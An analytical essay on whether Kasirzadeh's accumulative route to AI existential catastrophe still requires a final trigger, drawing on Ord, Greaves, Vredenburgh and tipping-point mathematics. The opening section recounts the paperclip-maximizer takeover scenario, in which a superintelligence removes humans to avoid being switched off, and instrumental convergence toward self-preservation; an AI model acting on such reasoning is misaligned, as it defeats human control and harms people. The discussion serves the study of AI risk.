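# Does an accumulative AI catastrophe still need a final trigger?

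## The accumulative hypothesis and the objection to it

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a loss of prospects from which humanity cannot recover. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the related term "existential risk" in a 2002 paper. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe more briefly as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* quotes a passage in which Ord leaves the exact threshold vague but requires that the greater part of that potential be gone.

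This is a high bar. A plague that killed a billion people would not meet it if the survivors rebuilt. A collapse of civilisation may not meet it either, since the Effective Altruism Forum entry *existential catastrophe* counts a collapse only if it is both global and irreversible.

Most classic writing on how AI might bring about such an outcome is about takeover. The standard illustration is a thought experiment that Bostrom published in 2003, in which someone gives a superintelligent machine the goal of making as many paper clips as possible. The machine works out that people might switch it off, which would mean fewer paper clips, and that human bodies contain atoms it could use, so it gets rid of the people. The story relies on two general claims. According to the orthogonality thesis, intelligence and goals vary independently, so a brilliant system can have an idiotic goal. According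 to the instrumental convergence thesis, such a system will try to preserve itself and remove obstacles almost whatever its goal is. Whether or not these claims are true, the catastrophe in the story is a distinct event, with a before and an after.

### Two hypotheses

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Atoosa Kasirzadeh named this familiar picture and described a second one. Kasirzadeh, a philosopher then at the University of Edinburgh and the Alan Turing Institute, circulated the paper as a preprint in January 2024, and the journal *Philosophical Studies* published it in 2025.

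The familiar view, called the decisive hypothesis, is that AI would cause existential catastrophe through an abrupt, large-scale event. Kasirzadeh states it in terms of artificial superintelligence because the best-known authors do, but she adds in a footnote that a narrower system with extremely dangerous capabilities would fit the hypothesis equally well.

Kasirzadeh's alternative is the accumulative hypothesis, in which AI causes a long series of less severe disruptions. Society could live with each one, but together they reduce its resilience, meaning the size of shock it can absorb and still recover from. Erosion is this gradual loss of resilience. The disruptions come from what people usually call the ethical or social risks of AI. Kasirzadeh lists six kinds: unaccountable systems and owners, bias, misinformation, loss of privacy, malicious use, and damage to political, economic and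 environmental stability. Many researchers treat these risks as a separate subject from human extinction, but she thinks they are the early stages of a process that may lead to it.

In Kasirzadeh's definition, the disruptions erode resilience "until some stressor event triggers unrecoverable collapse". Her abstract and conclusion both use "a triggering event" in the same place. A trigger here is a distinct event, such as a war or a blackout, that sets off the final collapse. So a critic who points out that the accumulative route needs a trigger has not uncovered a hidden assumption, because Kasirzadeh includes the trigger in her definition.

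She is not entirely consistent about it, though. In another passage she writes that catastrophe could emerge "not from a decisive event" and that the weakened state primes the world for collapse, "particularly when further stressed by external events". The word "particularly" allows for a collapse with no outside push. So does a graph in the paper that plots the severity of risk against time, with a steep rise for the decisive route, a slow climb for the accumulative one, and a dashed line for the threshold of catastrophe. Her description of the slow climb includes no trigger.

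Her two analogies for the build-up of AI harms, greenhouse gas emissions and the proliferation of nuclear weapons, also differ in whether harm needs a final trigger. Enough greenhouse gas changes the climate without any further event, but a stockpile of warheads, however large, destroys no cities until someone launches them. The objection therefore has little force if AI harms build up like emissions, but initially looks nearly right if they build up like warheads.

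Kasirzadeh illustrates the idea with a scenario she calls "perfect storm MISTER", after Manipulation, Insecurity, Surveillance, Trust erosion, Economic destabilisation and Rights infringement. It is set in 2040 (2035 in an earlier draft), when deepfakes are nearly impossible to tell from the truth and propagandists tailor them to individuals. Household devices give criminals a way into homes and are used to attack infrastructure. Governments of every kind use AI to watch their citizens, who censor themselves and stop trusting institutions. Automation has put masses of people out of work, the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth, and the world economy has split into an American and a Chinese bloc. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. Billions of people lose electricity, already unsteady financial markets crash, riots follow, and years of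 disinformation hamper every attempt to restore order. Faults in AI systems spread through hospitals and communications. Governments, busy with their own crises, cannot coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

Kasirzadeh calls the grid attack "the tipping point", but a tipping point is usually a level of stress at which a system's functioning state disappears or can no longer hold, and an attack is an event. Wars follow the blackout, so a critic looking for the final trigger has two candidates, the attack and the wars, and Kasirzadeh doesn't settle which it was. Kasirzadeh doesn't fully settle the outcome either, ending with recovery "extremely challenging" and irreversible collapse a real possibility.

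### The objection in premises

The objection is that smaller harms only make society vulnerable, so something else must still cause the catastrophe, and that something else is what everyone was already worried about. The reconstruction below spells out each step so that readers can see where the argument might be challenged.

1. Accumulated AI harms lower society's resilience, and that is all they contribute.
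2. A society with low resilience has not suffered an existential catastrophe. It still functions and could still recover.
3. So if an existential catastrophe does happen, some further event must bring it about.
4. That further event is the decisive one.

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh, of the London School of Economics, comes close to this argument without making it. Her *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle* is a commentary on a paper by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne about how humanity might survive powerful AI. She calls accumulative risks "aggregative" and describes them as weakening different systems over time until they are vulnerable to a triggering event. That description fits the first three steps. Her model case is a financial crisis, which no single powerful bank creates by manipulating the world economy. Banks hold less and less cash in reserve,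 and for years nothing goes wrong, because a bank that runs short can borrow from another. Then reserves fall below some level, and a shock that the system would once have absorbed brings it down. Vredenburgh takes this to show that aggregative risk is distinct. An objector could use the same example to argue that the shock was the crisis and the thin reserves were background.

People who press the objection tend to draw two conclusions from it at once, and they need separating.

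One conclusion, the "collapse conclusion", is that the accumulative route collapses into the decisive one. On this view, there is only one kind of route to catastrophe, though the lead-up is sometimes longer.

The other is that accumulated harm is merely a risk factor, something that raises the chance of an existential catastrophe without being one. The term is Ord's, and he took the idea from public health. Researchers who measure the global burden of disease sort ill health by cause, such as cancer or heart attacks, but they also estimate how much of it would go away if nobody smoked, since smoking contributes to many diseases. Ord's main example is great-power war. He asks how far the total existential risk this century would fall if there were no chance of such a war, and thinks the answer might be as much as a tenth. He puts the total at about one in six, so a tenth of it would be roughly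 1.7 percentage points.

That number is a reason to doubt the word "merely". Ord estimates that great-power war could contribute at least as much existential risk as all natural risks combined, including asteroids and supervolcanoes. If accumulated AI harm were a risk factor of that size, the objection could be entirely correct without giving anyone a reason to worry less about the harm. Calling erosion a risk factor classifies it without establishing how much it matters.

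The collapse conclusion doesn't follow from it either. Suppose erosion has gone so far that an ordinary regional blackout would cause total collapse. The erosion would still be a risk factor by Ord's definition, because it raised the chance of a catastrophe without being one itself. But it would be odd to class the result with the paper clip machine under the decisive hypothesis, when the only abrupt event was a blackout of a kind societies ordinarily recover from.

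### Is lowered resilience already a catastrophe?

The second of the four steps looks the safest, since a fragile society is still a society, but whether the step holds depends on how one defines existential catastrophe. Hilary Greaves (2023) shows in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that there is more than one reasonable definition.

One of the definitions she examines works with expected value, which is the value of each possible future multiplied by its probability and added up. The probabilities are objective chances, of the sort one uses in saying that a fair coin has an even chance of heads, whatever anybody happens to believe. An existential catastrophe occurs between two times if the expected value of humanity's future drops between them by a large enough fraction. With the value of immediate extinction set at zero, the condition is

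EV(earlier) − EV(later) > α × EV(earlier),

where α is the fraction that counts as large. Greaves leaves α open. She suggests that 90% would do and that 50% would also be reasonable.

This formula doesn't require an abrupt event, so erosion alone can satisfy it. Suppose, using made-up figures, that a healthy society faces a shock too big for it once in a thousand years on average, a 0.1% chance each year. Erosion then lowers its resilience until much more common shocks could destroy it, and the yearly chance rises to 10%. Suppose also that repairing the damage would take twenty years. Over that time, the healthy society has a 98% chance of surviving (0.999 multiplied by itself twenty times), and the eroded one has a 12% chance (0.9 multiplied by itself twenty times). If the future is worth 100 when society survives and nothing when it doesn't, erosion has cut expected value from 98 to 12,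 a drop of about 88%. At an α of 50%, the existential catastrophe has already happened, although society is still functioning and no trigger has occurred, while at an α of 90% the drop is slightly too small to count.

The objector can fairly reply that the eroded society might be lucky. One time in eight it would reach the end of the twenty years, repair itself and carry on, and we would then have to say that humanity went through an existential catastrophe and recovered. That fits poorly with the ordinary meaning of the term, which requires the loss to be unrecoverable. Convergence Analysis warns against this confusion between a risk of catastrophe and the catastrophe itself. On the ordinary meaning, the objector can keep the second step as long as recovery remains a real possibility.

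Under another of the definitions that Greaves considers, an existential catastrophe is an event that brings about the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. She worries that this definition is too broad. If someone helps a stranger across the road, and a long chain of accidents leads from this to a permanent dictatorship a century later, the help would count as an existential catastrophe. One fix she discusses is to count only causal chains that are fairly predictable, or that would survive small changes in the starting conditions. The erosion in the example above would pass that test, because society would probably still fall if the next shock came at a different time or place. So a reader who thinks of a catastrophe as whatever robustly brings about the loss may end up calling the erosion the catastrophe and treating the trigger as a detail.

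### Three meanings of "decisive"

The fourth step is that the further event is the decisive one. "Decisive" has at least three meanings in this literature, and the step is close to trivial on only one of them. This ambiguity makes the step sound like a truism.

In a chapter for the United Nations' 2020 Human Development Report, which Kasirzadeh quotes, Ord takes a catastrophe to be "a single decisive event" and contrasts this with a combination of events that is bad in sum. He also calls a true existential catastrophe "the decisive moment of human history", the point where we failed. Kasirzadeh reads him as saying that existential catastrophes are sudden and cataclysmic, which is one possible reading. It gives the first meaning of "decisive", abrupt and large, which she builds into the decisive hypothesis.

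In passages of *The Precipice* collected by Convergence Analysis, however, Ord allows for catastrophes that take a very long time to unfold. He writes that climate change might not end humanity this century, but that our actions now might all but lock in such an end, in which case this could still be the time of the existential catastrophe. When he estimates the risk from a slow danger over the next hundred years, he is estimating the chance that it passes its point of no return in that period, after which the outcome can no longer be averted, whether or not anyone notices. For Ord, a catastrophe can even occur without any dramatic event, such as when humanity irrevocably gives up on further technology. He compares this to parents choosing not to educate their child, which causes no immediate suffering but may lock in a terrible result.

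So in a second sense, the decisive moment is the one that fixes the outcome, regardless of its size or speed. The 2020 essay *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes* points out that some existential catastrophes would involve no sudden spike in deaths or economic damage, and that the people living through one might like it. In an example from Greaves, a dictatorship takes over the world and, thanks to advanced AI, can never fall, but only its inner circle knows this. Everyone else organises resistance and keeps hoping. Intuitively, the catastrophe happened at the takeover. If people later find out that their hopes were empty, they are learning about that catastrophe, not suffering a second one.

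Vredenburgh supplies the third meaning, in which decisive risks come from agents who act intentionally and have centralised control over the means of destruction. Her example is nuclear war, because a few people control the weapons and could choose to use them. This is narrower than Kasirzadeh's definition, which doesn't mention intention. Vredenburgh's would exclude a runaway accident that nobody intended, even if it were abrupt, large and final.

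If "decisive" means fixing the outcome, it seems to follow that the further event is decisive, because society could recover before it and cannot recover afterwards. But the collapse conclusion places the accumulative route under the decisive hypothesis, which is about abrupt, large-scale events. That conclusion follows only if the event that fixes the outcome must be abrupt and large, and the argument has no premise establishing this.

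The final trigger may not even determine whether a society collapses. Suppose a society can no longer rebuild its resilience, and shocks big enough to finish it are certain to arrive sooner or later. Its collapse is then already inevitable, and it passed the point of no return earlier, during the erosion. The trigger determines when the society collapses, and perhaps how, but it is decisive only in being the last of a long series of blows.

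An objector can retreat to saying that "decisive" just means that some distinct event comes at the end. The collapse conclusion then becomes the weaker claim that every accumulative catastrophe ends with some event. Kasirzadeh could accept this, since it restates the end of her definition.

### What size has to do with it

A better version of the objection concerns how much the trigger could have done by itself. If shocks are rated from 0 to 100, a healthy society might recover from anything up to 80, but after years of erosion it might recover only from shocks up to 30.

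A shock of 20 brings down neither society. A shock of 90 brings down the eroded society, but it is a self-sufficient trigger, meaning that it would have brought down the healthy one as well. If an all-out nuclear war of that size ends an eroded world, the erosion may have made the last years more miserable, but it was not needed to end that world. In this case the objector is right, and the supposedly accumulative catastrophe is a decisive one.

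A shock between 30 and 80, such as one of 50, ends the eroded society, but the healthy one recovers. Neither the shock nor the erosion would have been enough alone. The objector can still point out that the shock came last, but it is just as true that the society would have survived the shock without the erosion.

The trigger in this middle range need not be small. The grid attack in the MISTER scenario abruptly cuts power to billions of people on three continents. Superintelligence aside, Kasirzadeh's decisive hypothesis covers abrupt, large-scale events that lead to extinction or unrecoverable decline. If the MISTER scenario ends in unrecoverable collapse, the grid attack is such an event, and her main example of the accumulative hypothesis fits both definitions. To separate the two hypotheses, she would need to add that the event in a decisive catastrophe would have been terminal even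 without the earlier damage.

### The reply in Kasirzadeh's text

Kasirzadeh could answer this objection, because she never relies on the absence of a trigger to distinguish her two hypotheses. She instead uses three contrasts from systems analysis, the study of how the connected parts of a whole affect one another.

The first difference is the source of the disturbance. A decisive catastrophe comes from a single misaligned superintelligence, whereas an accumulative one comes from many AI systems of different kinds, each causing local trouble.

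The second contrast is in how harm spreads. A superintelligence affects every important system at once, from factories to energy grids. Ordinary AI systems affect particular clusters of institutions, so their effects spread along only some connections and grow where they meet.

Finally, the two scenarios develop differently. The paper clip machine acquires computing power, which makes it better at acquiring more, and nothing limits this growth the way a shortage of prey limits a population of predators. The process therefore accelerates in one direction. In the accumulative case, disruptions slowly reinforce one another, and society becomes less able to correct itself as they do.

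All of this is compatible with a trigger at the end. Suppose two patients die of infections, one previously healthy and the other after ten years of losing their immune system. A doctor would not conclude that they had the same illness just because both died of an infection. Kasirzadeh can likewise argue that her two routes differ in where the damage starts, how it spreads and how it grows, even if both end with a trigger.

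As far as it goes this is a good reply, but there are three things it leaves unanswered.

In the MISTER scenario, the long build-up fits Kasirzadeh's description of the accumulative pattern much better than the end does. In the scenario's last days, the disturbance comes from one orchestrated attack, spreads rapidly from the grids to the markets to the streets, and develops as a chain of failures in which each makes the next worse and little counteracts them. On all three counts, the final stage looks more like the decisive pattern than the accumulative one. An objector can accept her contrasts between the two patterns and say that they describe years of accumulation followed by a few weeks of decisive catastrophe.

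Her definition also sets no upper limit on the size of the trigger. It requires "some stressor event", which could be a minor cyberattack or an exchange of thousands of nuclear warheads. A nuclear exchange of that size could satisfy the definition even if the earlier erosion contributed nothing to the catastrophe, which cannot be what she intends.

Kasirzadeh also doesn't say what would have happened if the same attack had hit a world that had not already been weakened. In her scenario, distrust hinders efforts to restore order and domestic crises stop governments from working together, so presumably a more trusting and better coordinated world would have turned the power back on. That is the right kind of reply to the objection, but it is only implied by a story, and she doesn't estimate how much difference the erosion made. She leaves the question of where the critical thresholds lie outside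 the paper's scope and calls for computer simulations to test the hypothesis.

Kasirzadeh explicitly answers two other objections, but not this one. The first is that civilisations have collapsed before without causing human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse. She replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected than any earlier one, and cites COVID-19 as a local health crisis that disrupted economies everywhere. This reply addresses whether the outcome would be severe enough to count as existential, and it is only half convincing, because the pandemic shows how a shock becomes global but not that the damage would be irreversible. The second objection is that the accumulative model is too complex to be useful for prediction. She replies that the complexity is real, and that a model which includes it can guide the monitoring of thresholds and early warning signs. One could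 accept both replies and still think that the accumulative hypothesis is the decisive hypothesis with a longer lead-up.

Vredenburgh may offer the best reason to resist that thought, by considering what would prevent each kind of catastrophe. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne suggest that a serious accident might shock the public into banning dangerous AI, as accidents at nuclear plants turned people against nuclear power. Vredenburgh finds this plausible for decisive risks but doubts it for at least some accumulative ones, because a system that is losing resilience can keep absorbing shocks until its resilience is almost gone. The banks with shrinking reserves kept surviving, so nobody tightened the rules. She also notes that if technical progress stalled before anyone built a superintelligence, the danger of takeover would recede but the accumulative danger would remain, since it comes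 from the widespread use of ordinary systems.

Both points hold even if every accumulative catastrophe ends with a trigger. They don't refute the objection, which is about what the routes are, not what to do. But they do suggest that merging the two routes would lose useful information.

### What to ask of a scenario

The strength of the objection depends on the scenario. It is right when an enormous war destroys a world that already had some AI troubles, but much weaker when a blackout brings the world down. To judge the objection, one has to ask five questions about a particular scenario, in this order, because the early answers can make the later questions unnecessary.

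1. **Can erosion finish alone?** If the accumulated harms can carry society past recovery with no distinct event at the end, there is no trigger to argue about and the objection fails for that scenario at its first step. Gradual disempowerment, in which people lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI takes over their part in them, is a candidate.

2. **If not, how large must the trigger be?** This asks for the smallest shock that would finish the society in its eroded condition, the 30 in the example above. It matters because smaller shocks tend to be more common. A society that only an asteroid could finish is in a different position from one that has to get through every winter without a major power failure.

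3. **Did erosion help to produce the trigger?** The objection treats the trigger as something that arrives from outside. In the MISTER scenario it doesn't. Kasirzadeh describes the grid attack as the culmination of the same cybersecurity threats that had been wearing society down for years. When erosion makes the final event more likely as well as more deadly, it does more than lower resilience, and the first premise is false. A route on which erosion and an abrupt event both do causal work is a hybrid pathway.

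4. **Would the trigger have been terminal anyway?** Here one compares the event that actually happened with the limit for a healthy society, the 80 in the example. If the event exceeds it, the trigger was self-sufficient and the collapse was coming with or without the erosion, unless the erosion also helped to produce the trigger.

5. **What would have happened without each?** One has to run the story twice. Take away the erosion and see whether society survives the trigger, remembering that the trigger may vanish along with the erosion that produced it. Then put the erosion back, take away the trigger, and see how long society lasts. In the earlier example, where the eroded society faced a one-in-ten chance each year of a shock it could not survive, preventing one such shock would buy it another ten years on average.

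## Whether erosion alone can cause collapse

For decades, mathematicians and ecologists have studied systems that collapse under slowly growing pressure, such as lakes, forests and the climate. At least in theory, some of these systems collapse without a final trigger. This bears on the objector's claim that some further event must always cause the collapse, though it doesn't show whether AI could make a society collapse in the same way. The research also offers a way to work out how large the triggering event has to be when there is one.

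### Three kinds of tipping

A stable state is one that a system returns to after a small disturbance. In *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (2026), Hastings and colleagues say a system tips when the stable state it has been in disappears or stops being stable. In *Tipping points in open systems* (2011), Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues distinguish three ways a system can lose a stable state, including this one. A marble resting in a shallow bowl illustrates all three.

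In threshold tipping, the bowl slowly flattens. The marble stays in place for a long time, because even a faint hollow will hold it, but once the hollow is gone it rolls away without being pushed. In noise tipping, the bowl keeps its shape, but someone jogs the table hard enough to send the marble over the rim. In rate tipping, the bowl keeps its shape and the table stays still, but someone pulls the bowl sideways too quickly for the marble to keep up.

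Ashwin and colleagues produce all three kinds of tipping in one simple model of the Earth's temperature, in which ice reflects sunlight and so makes a cold planet colder. For threshold tipping, they dim the sun by 0.04% of its starting strength each year, with no random disturbances. The warm state eventually vanishes and the temperature drops sharply. For noise tipping, they fix every setting and add random fluctuations, which eventually push the planet out of its warm state. For rate tipping, they remove the noise and move two settings from one pair of values to another at different speeds. The planet returns to its warm state at a speed of 0.18 on their scale but never does at 0.19, even though the settings start and finish at the same values.

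So only noise tipping needs a shock, and even then a run of small fluctuations in the same direction can have the same effect as a large one, though this may take a long time. Ashwin and colleagues cite an earlier study of the same climate model that put the typical time between random jumps at about 100,000 years.

Rate tipping is the least familiar of the three, and it may be what people have in mind when they worry that AI is changing things too fast. Ashwin and colleagues give a simple rule for when it happens. If conditions move at speed *r*, and a system closes a fraction *m* of the gap between itself and those conditions per unit of time, the system trails behind by a steady distance of *r*/*m*. It tips if that distance exceeds the largest gap it can tolerate.

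As an example with made-up numbers, suppose that each year workers and schools close a fifth of the gap between the skills people have and the skills employers want. If demand shifts by one unit a year, the gap settles at five units. If it shifts by two, the gap settles at ten. A society that can function with a gap of up to eight survives the slower shift but not the faster one, even if both lead to the same set of jobs in the end. Kasirzadeh's MISTER scenario describes something similar. By 2040, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, too quickly for workers to move into other work.

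### A society in one equation

A single equation is enough to show threshold tipping and noise tipping together:

dx/dt = x − x³ − s

Here *x* is the state of society, *s* is accumulated stress, and dx/dt is the rate at which *x* changes. Society improves when dx/dt is positive and worsens when it is negative. The numbers are invented for illustration. Nobody has measured a society on this scale, and the equation leaves out almost everything about real societies.

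With no stress, society stays put at *x* = 1, the functioning state, because the terms *x* and *x*³ cancel. If some misfortune pushes *x* down to 0.9, then *x* − *x*³ is 0.171, which is positive, so society climbs back to 1. The terms also cancel at *x* = 0, but that balance is unstable. Zero is the danger line because society recovers from just above it but slides down to −1, the collapsed state, from just below it.

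For positive *x*, we can think of *x* − *x*³ as society's power to repair itself and *s* as the stress that wears it down. Repair power peaks at 0.385, when *x* = 0.577. As long as stress is below 0.385, repair and stress balance at some state, and society can stay there. Once stress goes above 0.385, it exceeds repair power at every positive *x*, so the functioning state no longer exists and society declines from wherever it is.

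*Tipping Points and Cascading Transitions* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same equation to explain tipping in the Earth system, but with the sign of the stress reversed. It gives the exact threshold as 2√3/9.

The collapse is also hard to undo. Just past the threshold, society falls to about −1.16. Removing all the stress would then raise it only to −1, because the collapsed state is also stable. Reversing the collapse by changing the stress alone would require a stress of −0.385, which means active help as strong as the pressure that caused it. A ruined country might get such help from its neighbours, but after a global collapse there would be no one outside to provide it. A big enough stroke of luck could still push society back over the danger line, so collapse in the model isn't strictly permanent, but relieving the pressure afterwards may not be enough to reverse it.

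Society doesn't collapse immediately when stress passes the tipping point of 0.385. At a stress of 0.40, a society that starts at *x* = 0.60 takes about eleven units of the model's time to fall to zero, because repair nearly matches stress for much of the way down. For comparison, a healthy society gets over most of a small disturbance in about one unit. If someone cuts the stress from 0.40 to 0.30 while *x* is still at 0.50, society recovers, but the same cut comes too late once *x* has dropped below 0.34. The point of no return therefore comes after the tipping point, and there may be a while between them when cutting the stress could still save society.

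The equation can't produce rate tipping. However suddenly stress rises, if it stops short of 0.385, society stays above the danger line and settles into its new, lower balance. A model of rate tipping needs something like the moving skills gap.

### How the necessary shock shrinks

The equation also gives the size of the trigger needed for collapse when erosion alone hasn't caused it. A shock is a sudden drop in *x*. It causes collapse if it takes society from its functioning state to below the danger line, so the smallest shock that can do this equals the distance between the two.

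Stress narrows the distance between the functioning state and the danger line by lowering the first and raising the second. At a stress of 0.30, the functioning state is at 0.79 and the danger line is at 0.34, so a drop of 0.45 is enough to cause collapse, compared with 1.00 in a healthy society. At a stress of 0.38, the two are at 0.63 and 0.52, and a drop of 0.11 is enough. At 0.385 they meet, and no shock is needed.

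This shrinking has also been observed in laboratory populations. *Generic Indicators for Loss of Resilience Before a Tipping Point* (2012) mapped the conditions under which replicate populations of budding yeast collapsed. The closer a population was to its tipping point, the more vulnerable it was to disturbance.

How much this matters depends on how often shocks of each size occur. In most areas of life, small misfortunes are more common than large ones, so let shocks of size *z* or more arrive at an average rate of 0.001/*z*² a year. Shocks of at least 1.00 then come once in a thousand years, and halving the size makes them four times as frequent. If stress stays at one level for fifty years, and society recovers fully between shocks, the chance of at least one fatal shock is

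1 − exp(−50 × 0.001/z²),

where *z* is the smallest fatal shock at that level of stress.

| Stress | Smallest fatal shock | Average wait for one | Chance within fifty years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1,000 years | 5% |
| 0.30 | 0.45 | 200 years | 22% |
| 0.38 | 0.11 | 11 years | 99% |
| above 0.385 | none necessary | no wait | collapse follows unless stress falls in time |

Shocks arrive at exactly the same rate in the third row as in the first, but the stressed society in the third row can't survive a shock that the healthy one would recover from many times in a century.

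The percentages depend heavily on the invented rate. If the rate is 0.001/*z* instead, so that halving the size of a shock only doubles its frequency, the three chances become 5%, 11% and 37%. The chance still rises with stress because the smallest fatal shock still shrinks, but collapse is no longer nearly certain at the highest stress level. Putting real numbers on a scenario would therefore require knowing how common small shocks are as well as how fragile society has become.

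Assuming full recovery between shocks is also optimistic, because a system close to a threshold recovers more slowly even from small disturbances. Fang and colleagues derive the recovery rate for this equation as 3*x*² − 1, apart from the sign. It falls from 2 in the healthy society to 0.19 at a stress of 0.38, roughly a tenfold slowdown. Two shocks of 0.06, neither fatal alone, could then together cause collapse if the second came before society had recovered from the first.

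So far the stress has stayed at one level. Suppose instead that it rises steadily from zero to the threshold over fifty years, with the original rate of shocks, and that society keeps pace with it. The chance that a fatal shock arrives before stress reaches 0.38 is only about 21%, so roughly four societies in five reach that level without one. The threshold is then less than eight months away, and erosion alone has brought them close to it, even if a shock strikes in the remaining months.

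A fragile society that still functions can collapse because the same pressure continues a little longer. The objector's third premise, that a catastrophe needs some further event to bring it about, is therefore false as a claim about what must happen. When there is a trigger, it can be an ordinary disturbance, and the closer society is to the threshold, the more ordinary it can be.

### Whether a global society has a threshold

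Even if all of this is correct, it may not apply to the real world. Nobody has shown that a global society has such a threshold, or that AI harms push society towards one.

Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues (2009) write in *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* that systems as different as ecosystems, financial markets and the climate can have tipping points, but that predicting these points in advance is extremely difficult. In a passage quoted in Kloor's *Just Before Collapse* (2009), they explain that researchers may find out where the thresholds are in systems they can watch tip repeatedly, such as lakes. This favours the objector. Researchers can make yeast populations collapse repeatedly in a laboratory, but there is only one global society, and finding its threshold this way would mean letting it collapse.

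Smaller social systems do seem to tip, though seldom as neatly as in the equation. *From Critical Transitions to Sustainability Transformations* (Krueger, Halder and colleagues, 2026), a review posted before peer review, compares eleven kinds of transition, from magnets to energy systems. Sociologists coined the phrase "tipping point" for one of these cases. Between the 1940s and the 1970s, white residents left many American neighbourhoods once the share of Black residents passed some level. Early researchers looked for a universal threshold and found none. Later researchers found thresholds that varied by city and correlated with racial attitudes, which were themselves changing. Between 1970 and 2010, the link with attitudes weakened, and tipping came to depend more on whether residents could find housing elsewhere.

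The threshold was real in some places, but it moved, and finding it took data from many neighbourhoods. The evidence on poverty traps is also mixed. In theory, a poor household or country can be stuck in a stable state that only a large push will end, like the collapsed state in the equation. Krueger and colleagues report that the evidence is more complicated than this, and that trials in poor communities point to specific remedies such as healthcare, education and savings accounts.

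Whether a system has one sharp threshold may depend on how much its parts differ. Krueger and colleagues describe a bundle of fibres under a growing load. When a fibre breaks, the remaining ones take over its load. If all the fibres are about equally strong, the first few breaks can make the whole bundle fail at once. If their strengths vary widely, the stronger fibres can carry the load of the weaker ones that break, so damage builds up gradually and there is no single catastrophic threshold. The sociologist Mark Granovetter's model of how people join a riot or adopt a new habit has the same structure, with people in place of fibres.

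Countries, banks and power companies differ a great deal, which is a reason to expect gradual damage. But institutions that all relied on the same few AI systems might start to fail under the same conditions, which would make them more like the uniform bundle. This is a guess that researchers could investigate.

Society wouldn't be safe even without a sharp threshold. Enough pressure for long enough can push the Amazon forest beyond safe limits, even though there is limited evidence for a single tipping point for the whole forest, according to Krueger and colleagues. Lost trees may take hundreds or thousands of years to replace. Erosion alone could also make a society decline smoothly, without any tipping, to a level from which it can't recover.

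The claim that AI harms push society towards a threshold is even harder to support. The equation treats stress as a single number, as if deepfakes, unemployment and surveillance all added up. In the Amazon, warming and deforestation each lower the amount of the other that the forest can bear. AI harms might combine in the same way, but they might also partly cancel out. For instance, heavy surveillance could destroy trust in government but make it harder to organise an attack on the power grid.

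The equation also leaves out adaptation, in which people notice that things are going badly and do something about it. *Social dynamics can delay or prevent climate tipping points* (2025) joined a climate model to a model of how people change their behaviour, and found that action by society could put off a tipping point indefinitely. The most effective change was getting people to learn from one another faster. Krueger and colleagues describe a real experiment on a much smaller scale. Ecologists stopped adding nutrients to a lake when warning signs crossed a preset level, and this reversed a developing bloom of cyanobacteria, or blue-green algae, which can be toxic.

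Adding adaptation to the model shows how quickly society must repair harm to stay below the threshold. Suppose new AI harms add 0.03 to the stress every year, and society removes 10% of the accumulated stress. Stress then rises until the two amounts are equal, and levels off at 0.30, so harm can continue forever without stress reaching the threshold of 0.385. But if the repair rate drops to 7% a year, the level at which stress would settle rises to 0.43, and stress crosses the threshold after about fifteen years even though the yearly harms haven't increased.

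The accumulative hypothesis therefore depends heavily on whether AI harms damage people's ability to respond to them. Kasirzadeh thinks they do. People who no longer trust any source of information would plausibly be slower to agree on what has gone wrong. But repeated scandals and accidents might also lead them to regulate AI more strictly, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

I would not call this a draw, because the two sides are arguing about different claims.

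The objector is right that nobody has found the threshold, which is a good reason not to assign a high probability to collapse by erosion alone. But the lack of evidence for a threshold can't establish the third premise, that a further event is always necessary.

### The size of the trigger in MISTER

Kasirzadeh writes in her introduction that once society is fragile enough, "a modest perturbation" could set off the collapse. But she also compares a system at its tipping point to a glass that shatters under increasing pressure. In that comparison, erosion causes the collapse without a final trigger, because the growing pressure is enough to break the glass.

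Kasirzadeh's main scenario illustrates neither of these. The MISTER collapse begins with an extremely large cyberattack on the power grid, not a modest one. Power and markets still work until then, and Kasirzadeh doesn't say whether they would have kept working without the attack.

The size of the trigger that occurs is only an upper limit on the size that was needed. If the grid attack is a shock of 0.9 on the invented scale, it would bring down a society with a stress of 0.38, though a shock of 0.11 could have been enough. It would also bring down a society with a stress of only 0.10, for which the smallest fatal shock is about 0.84. A reader who knew only that the attack caused a collapse couldn't tell whether the society had been close to collapse or still fairly robust.

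A smaller trigger would have made the scenario better evidence for the hypothesis. If a storm had cut the power in one region for a week, and that had led to the financial crash, the riots and the wars, society's fragility would have had to explain nearly all of the collapse. The evidence would have been stronger still if Kasirzadeh had left out the attack and described how the markets, hospitals and governments stopped working under the pressures she had already listed. As written, MISTER doesn't show whether erosion alone could cause collapse, and it implies only that the trigger need not be larger than the attack it describes.

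### Trends and last straws

A decline alone is not evidence of a threshold, though people worried about accumulated harm can easily read one into any graph that goes down. If trust in government has fallen for thirty years, that alone does not show that society is approaching a tipping point.

To see why, it helps to compare the society in the equation with a second one that follows the rule dx/dt = 1 − s − x. The second society has no threshold, so it always settles at 1 − s and recovers from a shock of any size. With no stress, both societies are at 1.00. At a stress of 0.38, the first has fallen to 0.63 and the second to 0.62, so someone who measured only how well they were doing would see almost no difference. When stress rises to 0.40, the first collapses to −1.16, while the second slips to 0.60.

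The two societies differ beforehand in how they respond to small disturbances. The one without a threshold recovers as quickly as it always has, while the other now takes about ten times as long. Slower recovery is therefore better evidence of a threshold than decline is. *Early warning signals of extinction in deteriorating environments* (2010) makes the same argument about animal populations, that if a worsening environment is pushing a population past a threshold beyond which extinction is almost certain, slow recovery should give warning of it.

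Ashwin and colleagues point out that noise tipping and rate tipping need no loss of stability, so there is no reason to expect the usual warning signs before them. Krueger and colleagues report that warning signs often appeared in five well-documented shifts in natural lakes, but that different signs agreed poorly with one another. Anyone who claims that AI is pushing society towards a threshold should at least be able to name the feedback that would keep the decline going and show that recovery from ordinary setbacks is taking longer than it used to.

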